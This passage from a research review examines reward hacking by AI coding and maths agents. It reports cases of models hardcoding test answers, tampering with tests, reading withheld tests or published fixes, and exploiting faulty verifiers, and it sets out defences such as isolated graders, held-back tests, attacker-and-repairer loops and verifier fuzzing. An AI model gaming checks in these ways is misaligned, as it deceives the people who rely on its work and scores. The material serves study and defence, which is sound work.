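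Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, but it still took shortcuts on some tasks. It wrote the easy parts itself and left the part worth optimizing to existing software, so they added stricter checks. They didn't measure hacking at different levels of difficulty, so they didn't test their explanation.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared training on hard and easy problem sets. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment where the model could interfere with the tests. The hard set contained problems that the model solved 20% of the time at the start. The easy set was the same size but included easier problems, which raised the starting solve rate to 49%.

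Without monitoring, all runs on the hard set learned to hack, compared with 60% on the easy set. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easy set, in runs of 400 steps. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems don't seem to have just delayed the hacking.

With ten runs per setting, the difference between 60% and 100% could be chance, but the statistical evidence for the delay is much stronger. Some of the delay may come from how Wong and colleagues define hacking, since they count a run as hacking once answers that use the loophole outnumber correct ones. A model that solves 20% of its problems reaches that point sooner than one that solves 49%, even if hacking grows at the same speed in both. The experiment also used only one small model.

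In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 training runs on programming tasks and found that starting with easy problems and moving on to hard ones made hacking worse. One possible reason is that training then ends with a long stretch of only hard problems, on which the model rarely earns reward honestly. But when Baronio and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on easy problems, its reward soon stopped improving.

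### A hard task or a hard hack

All the evidence so far comes from settings where the shortcut stayed about equally easy. Roth and colleagues also tested the reverse in Wordle by keeping the game the same and making the solution file harder to reach. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among many others. Hacking fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Two of the five models always opened the file when told where it was, but never did at any other level.

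Thaman found a similar effect from protecting the grader's files and adding stricter checks. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%).

In training, a model may still learn a harder shortcut, but more slowly. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes maths training in which the prompt gave away the answer, either directly or through a hint that took up to three steps to decode. The model learned to use the direct hint within a few training steps and took longer to learn the others, but its reward ended up close to the maximum in every case.

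Hacking can become less common when a task and its shortcut get harder together. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a number puzzle that they could pass by altering the puzzle or its test. It then gave the models ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests and counted the solutions written only to satisfy those tests. The table shows these solutions as a share of all those that passed the visible tests.

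| Model after training | HumanEval (easier) | LeetCode (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that hacks are harder to carry out on LeetCode. The drop is more striking because they count hacks as a share of passing programs. Fewer honest solutions pass on a harder set, so a constant number of hacks would make up a larger share of the passes. If 60% of the second model's programs were honest passes on HumanEval and 30% on LeetCode, hacks would make up 37% of all its programs on HumanEval and 5% on LeetCode.

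This is a counterexample to the claim that harder tasks always bring more hacking. It is weaker evidence about whether difficulty itself makes models more likely to hack, because HumanEval and LeetCode differ in more than difficulty. A program that always returns the same value may pass a few simple tests on one and almost never on the other. The same work also contains slight evidence that difficulty can increase hacking, since OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote the example solutions for the puzzle, occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a correct answer.

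The larger hacking gaps on longer programs in SpecBench don't settle the question either, because most of them came from honest failures.

### How many attempts make a rare shortcut likely

An exploit rate of 1% sounds low, but a search makes many attempts. If each attempt takes a shortcut with probability h, the chance that N independent attempts contain at least one is

1 − (1 − h)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of taking a shortcut, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one. At the 1.8% rate that Thaman measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hard variants, that chance is 84%.

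Whether the search returns a shortcut depends on how it chooses among the candidates. The table assumes that shortcuts always pass the visible checks, that honest but wrong answers never do, and that h is 1% on both tasks. The last row also assumes that the shortcut scores higher than an honest solution, as the lookup-table compiler did.

| Chance of returning a shortcut | Easy task (p = 80%) | Hard task (p = 1%) |
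|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% | 1% |
| First answer that passes, up to 100 attempts | 1.2% | 43% |
| Highest score among 100 attempts | 63% | 63% |

The middle row differs between the tasks because a correct answer rarely comes first on the hard task, as in the section on unit tests. A study of returned answers alone could therefore find far more hacking on hard tasks even if difficulty had no effect on the agent. In the last row, the easy task doesn't prevent hacking, because a single shortcut that scores higher than the correct answers is returned however many correct answers there are.

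The same arithmetic applies in training. If a model takes a shortcut 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing at least one shortcut, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Deng and colleagues found that drawing more answers per problem makes hacking take over sooner. But they also found that a model's initial hacking rate doesn't determine when this happens, so the arithmetic doesn't fully explain the timing.

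Even a small share of hacks among a model's training examples can have a large effect once reinforcement learning reinforces them. About 1.2% of the o4-mini solutions that Khalifa and colleagues used as examples were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B didn't learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was trained on these examples first, it hacked more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked after the same training.

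The 63% figure assumes that every task has the same 1% risk of a hack per attempt. If instead half the attempts are hacks on 2% of tasks and none are on the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts per task will turn up a hack on only 2% of tasks. Repeated runs on each task would distinguish these cases, but a more precise average wouldn't.

The attempts must also be independent, which they aren't if the agent remembers earlier ones. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, letting them remember earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the shortcut, but after using it once, they nearly always used it again.

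## Final tests kept out of the search

Agents that find a shortcut past the visible checks tend to reuse it, so something outside the search has to decide whether the answer is acceptable. A final test can do this, for honest mistakes as well as shortcuts, if it meets three conditions:

- It covers what the user wants, including cases that the visible checks leave out.
- The search can neither change it nor read it.
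- Its verdict gives the search nothing to work with.

In the bill-splitting example, a final test made up of bills that divide evenly would accept the rounding program. If a rejection message gave the correct split of 10 among 3 as 3.34, 3.33 and 3.33, the next version of the lookup program could store that answer too and pass without being any better at splitting bills. A rejection with no explanation reveals much less, but it still helps a search that can try again.

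### One use or many

Take the hard task from the section on unit tests, where the solve rate is 1% and 5% of wrong programs pass the visible tests. The search draws programs until one passes, and that program is correct only 17% of the time. Suppose the final test accepts every correct program, but also 10% of the wrong programs that reach it. Using it once gives these results:

- 17% of the time, it accepts a correct program.
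- 8% of the time, it accepts a wrong program (10% of the other 83%).
- 75% of the time, it rejects the program and the user gets no answer.

Without the final test, the user would get a wrong program 83% of the time. Using the test once removes nine tenths of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones.

Now suppose the search resumes after every rejection and stops only when the final test accepts something. Let g be the share of wrong programs reaching the final test that pass it. The chance that the accepted program is correct is

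p / (p + (1 − p)fg) = 0.01 / 0.01495 = 67%

The other 33% of the time, the user gets a wrong program. The final test has become another check to search against, and the two sets of tests together act like one visible suite with a false-pass rate of 0.5%.

| Submissions to the final test | Correct | Wrong but accepted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| 2 | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| 5 | 51% | 25% | 24% |
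| No limit | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Extra submissions produce more accepted answers, and two thirds of the accepted answers are correct in every row. Resuming is therefore worthwhile on this task if the harm from a wrong answer is less than twice the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is greater than that, even one submission does more harm than good on average, and allowing unlimited submissions makes the net harm about four times as large.

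Resuming the search after a failed final test also makes the test an unreliable measure of hacking. When the final test can be used only once, 25% of the programs that passed the visible tests pass it, and the hacking gap of 75 points is a clear warning. When it can be used without limit, every returned program passes both, so the gap is zero even though a third of the programs are wrong.

This matters much less on the easy task, which has a solve rate of 80%. The final test rejects only about 1% of the programs there, so the search rarely needs to resubmit.

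These figures assume independent draws, so each new wrong program has the same 10% chance of passing the final test. Real errors may be more repetitive. If the final test instead passes every wrong program on one task in ten and rejects every one on the other nine, a single use gives the same results as before, but resuming the search gives 92% correct and 8% wrong, because on most tasks no wrong program can pass, however many are submitted. By contrast, if an agent learns from its rejections, its share of wrong answers could be well above 33%.

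A final test used once also can't recover a better candidate that the search has discarded. It would have rejected SpecBench's lookup-table compiler, but recovering the genuine compiler would have taken further submissions.

### Steering with tests the agent writes

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a coding agent that steers its search with tests it writes itself and leaves the reference tests for the end. The agent fixes reported bugs in real software, and the design relies on the idea that reproducing a bug is easier than fixing it:

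1. A language model reads the bug report, and sometimes the code, and writes short scripts that check for the correct behaviour.
2. The system runs each script on the unrepaired code and keeps only those that fail, since a script that already passes can't show that a repair worked. It also drops scripts that time out, contain syntax errors or fail for a reason unrelated to the report.
3. The agent edits the code and runs the remaining scripts. Its score is the share of them that now pass, or zero if the edit breaks a check that used to pass.
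4. The reference tests run once, on the finished patch.

A patch that passes every script counts only as "promising". If no script remains after step 2, the system uses the project's existing tests instead and caps the score at 0.9, because nothing has confirmed that the bug is gone.

It is unclear how strictly the system separates the two sets of tests. When describing the self-written tests, Sengupta says that the agent's test command returns only their score and that the reference tests never steer the search. Elsewhere, Sengupta describes the command as running the task's real target tests mid-episode and returning the pass counts and the end of the error log. The pseudocode for one of the search methods also runs the target tests on each surviving candidate. According to the setup section, live runs used the self-written tests, so the other passages may describe development or an older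 version. If they describe the live system, its final tests were visible checks.

The results don't show whether the design helps. On 52 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 29 with all the search methods off, 32 with only the self-written tests on, and 34 with nearly all the methods on. Each figure comes from a single run. Another run was meant to test a method that changes the agent's settings, but the method made no changes. That run therefore had the same configuration as the one that solved 29, yet it solved 36. The difference of seven tasks between these two runs is larger than the gain of five from turning on nearly all the methods.

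Sengupta also dropped one method partly because a run with it solved only 26 of the same tasks. The reference tests therefore had some influence on the design, even if they never guided an individual search.

Self-written tests also tend to repeat the agent's mistakes, as the section on unit tests showed. *Multi-step SWE* describes an agent that built a web page layout engine and passed every public test, but sized floating elements incorrectly. Two public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. Across the benchmark, 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete without naming a problem failed the hidden grading. Agents that passed the same steps had more often compared their work with something independent, such as an outside test suite or the original program.

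That benchmark also separates the final tests from the search more firmly. The agent gets some public checks, but a separate container grades its work, mostly on hidden cases. The grader rebuilds the program from its source code and runs it so that the program has no permission to read the expected outputs or write the score. The developers attacked their own graders before release. In one attack, a submission reused stored results and appeared to run 194 times faster than the original code, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs every time it measures speed.

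### What held-back tests miss

In EvilGenie, held-back tests added little to a language model judge. On the 145 sound problems, Gabor and colleagues found that seven of Claude Code's programs passed the visible tests by hardcoding answers or using a heuristic that doesn't solve the general problem. Four of these programs failed the held-back tests and three passed, while two honest programs also failed. The best judges made no recorded errors on the sound problems, but the comparison included only 12 examples of reward hacking, too few to rank the judges reliably.

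The held-back tests were a random 30% of each problem's original tests, up to a limit of ten. They miss the same kinds of errors as the visible tests, so a heuristic that passes the visible tests will often pass the held-back ones too. They are good at catching solutions that store answers, which is why no hardcoded solution to a sound problem passed them all.

The judge also checks for cheating, whereas the held-back tests check whether a program works. The two honest programs were false alarms as evidence of cheating, but rejecting them was right for someone deciding whether to use them, because one test had exposed a real fault in each. Held-back tests also cost less to run than a judge, and text planted in the program can't change their results.

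Leaking even part of the answer can compromise a final test. In a September 2026 audit of 3,810 passing runs, Luo and colleagues describe a task in which the agent learned the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent made up a calculation whose output began with those characters and received full credit. If the answer was a hexadecimal code, a random output would match all six characters about once in 17 million tries, and a computer can make that many tries quickly.

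The agents in this audit far more often found the solution elsewhere in their environment. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Fable 5 had at least one confirmed violation on 73% of the 49 passed tasks in the comparison, mostly by reading the published fix in the project's version history. The rate was 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. It was 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer models may be better behaved, but Luo and colleagues warn that the test environments may also have differed.

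No final test of correctness can detect this copying, because the copied fix is correct. Someone who only wants the bug fixed might not mind, but copying matters when the score is supposed to measure what the model can do, or when training rewards the model for copying.

### How many tasks agents can hack

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three strong models were told to pass each task without doing the work, and could not see the verifier's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89.

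These are tasks that a model can hack when told to, so the count doesn't measure how often models hack them unprompted. The count is also uncertain. An earlier paper, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), appears to report the same audit, with the same 3,632 recorded hacks, but it counts 323 of 1,968 tasks as hackable (16%), and only 13 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. The counts may differ because the two papers merged overlapping tasks differently.

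Weak tests also let wrong answers into training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reran 873 solutions from a set used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. Zhang's comparison of two test suites showed that training on weak tests doesn't always do much damage.

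The same audit compared 134 published sets of benchmark results and found that models passed hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Most of this difference arises because hackable tasks tend to be easier for models to solve, rather than because hacking inflates scores. An attacking model has to produce a patch that passes, which is easier on tasks that models can solve anyway. Comparing only tasks that the attacker could pass left a real but modest difference.

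### Attacking the checks and repairing them

Developers usually repair a check after someone exploits it. Zeng and colleagues automated the search for weaknesses so that repairs can come first. They began by moving the verifier into a separate environment that receives only the files it needs to grade. Then they repeated three steps, up to 15 times per task:

1. An attacking model reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
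2. A repairing model changes the verifier, or the list of files it accepts, to block the attack.
3. The system checks that honest work still passes. One model reviews the change, known solutions run again, and another model solves the task from scratch.

A fairly weak model, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, did all of this, and stronger models then attacked the result. The table shows how often single attempts by Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

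| Tasks | Type of attempt | Original | Verifier isolated | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | Hack, verifier's code hidden | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal Bench | Hack, verifier's code readable | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Terminal Bench | Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| KernelBench (fast GPU programs) | Hack, verifier's code hidden | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| KernelBench (fast GPU programs) | Hack, verifier's code readable | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
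| KernelBench (fast GPU programs) | Honest | 98.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| SETA (generated command-line tasks) | Hack, verifier's code hidden | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| SETA (generated command-line tasks) | Hack, verifier's code readable | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| SETA (generated command-line tasks) | Honest | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |

Isolation accounted for much of the drop in successful attacks when attackers couldn't see the verifier's code, and for nearly all of it on KernelBench. It did little to stop attackers who could see the code, and most of their attempts succeeded even after the repairs. The repairs make it less critical to keep the code secret, but these verifiers still depend on that secrecy.

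The remaining hacks on Terminal Bench were concentrated on a few tasks. If every attempt had carried the same 12.1% risk, three attempts per task would have produced a hack on about 32% of tasks, but hacks occurred on only 17.6%. Finding and removing those tasks might help more than further repairs to the rest.

When the attacking model could read the verifier's code during the repair cycle, the finished verifiers accepted 12.1% of the hidden-code attacks on Terminal Bench, compared with 25.8% when it could not. Repeating the cycle lowered the success rate of attacks with readable code from 96.1% to 76.8% after two rounds and 63.1% after fifteen, as each repair exposed a different weakness.

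Skipping the checks on honest work made the verifiers stricter but not better. Attacks with readable code succeeded 57.5% of the time instead of 63.1%, but the success rate for honest work fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem in their earlier version, which checked repairs only against a reference solution. The repairing model blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the reference solution did not use. Even so, their repairs cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0% on KernelBench and from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench.

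The experiments included only tasks that the weak model could solve honestly. This makes sense because the method needs honest solutions to test its repairs, but it means the experiments don't show how well the method works on the hardest tasks. For those, the reference solution may be the only one known, so a repair that blocks every other approach could go unnoticed.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found that repairs worked on benchmarks that already kept the agent well separated from the grader, with each further round lowering the hack rate. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, new attacks easily got around the repairs.

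A repair can also seem complete while leaving another route open. After Luo and colleagues blocked a recorded route to a protected solution, the original attack failed when repeated. But a readable copy of a withheld test remained elsewhere in the environment, and a model read it in one of seven new attempts. In another case, three models had fetched the same reference file from different websites, so the team blocked network access instead of individual addresses. Fable 5 then passed honestly in one of three attempts, and the other two models never did.

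A language model's judgment that a repair worked can't replace running the repaired tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a language model judge reported that seven hackable tasks had been fixed. When the researchers ran the new tests on both the correct patch and the hack, they found that only one of the seven had been fixed.

### Testing the verifier with wrong answers

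Developers can also test a verifier before any model searches against it. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to find its faults. Most of the inputs were wrong answers made to look acceptable, such as a maths answer that mentions the right number but concludes with another. Ray ran them through deliberately faulty verifiers and stricter versions.

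| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted, faulty version | Wrong answers accepted, strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 83.2% | 0% |
| Commands to software tools | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray planted the faults and chose wrong answers that would exploit them, so neither column is a typical false-pass rate, and the zeros apply only to those answers. The results are more useful for comparing repairs. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the maths rate from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more precisely cut it to zero. For programs, ignoring printed text and checking only the returned value cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

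The faults were also easy to find without seeing the verifier's code. In 94 of 100 trials, a search that drew from a fixed set of answer templates needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that the faulty maths verifier accepted, and it never needed more than four.

Ray then tried some existing tools. Math-verify, an open-source maths checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the correct number without properly giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none and still passed all 40 correct answers, but it could read fewer answer formats. A third tool, which checks the format of software commands, accepted none of 80 bad commands, but it had failed to read any of them, so it would presumably have rejected good commands in the same format too.

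### Proofs of the wrong thing

Proof checkers never accept an invalid proof, so the section on dividing attempts treated their false-pass rate as zero. That rate is zero only relative to the specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. If the specification is too weak, a wrong program can still have a valid proof, and improving the checker won't prevent this.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose programs come with proofs that a computer checks. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then read some of the programs. One task described a packing problem, but its specification required only that the result not be negative. The model's program returned 0, and the proof checker correctly accepted it.

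In another task, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model wrote a program that called it. The program gives the right result, so a user would have no complaint. It is a problem only for training, because the model earned the reward without learning to solve the task.

Tan looked closely at only five tasks, so we don't know how much of the 58.1% came from weak specifications. To address this, Tan had a language model rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, not too revealing and not trivial. In a new run on those tasks, held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. The two runs used different tasks, so the lower figures partly reflect harder problems.

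Experts make the same kind of mistake. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites earlier work that found ten faults in the specifications of six verified Dafny systems, each of which allowed an incorrect program to pass. Language models also make such mistakes when they translate a task into a formal specification. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), two numbers had to share no common factor, but the model's specification required only that they not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Another model wrote a specification so restrictive that it rejected correct solutions.

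*DafnyCert* gives a way to expose weak specifications. It calls a specification weak if two programs can satisfy it and return different results for the same valid input. Anyone can confirm the weakness by checking both proofs and running both programs on that input.

For example, a specification for splitting a bill might require one share per person and no negative shares. A program that charges everyone nothing satisfies it, and so does the cent-counting program, so the specification is weak. Requiring the shares to add up to the total rules out charging nothing, but still allows one person to pay the whole bill. Also requiring that no two shares differ by more than a cent rules that out.

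This last version includes everything the user asked for, but it still counts as weak because it allows more than one result. When three people split 10 dollars, one program might charge the extra cent to the first person and another to the last, and both are correct. The definition can also count a mistaken specification as strong. A specification that requires each share to be the total divided by the number of people, rounded to the nearest cent, allows only one result for every bill, but every program that satisfies it charges the three people a total of 9.99 dollars.
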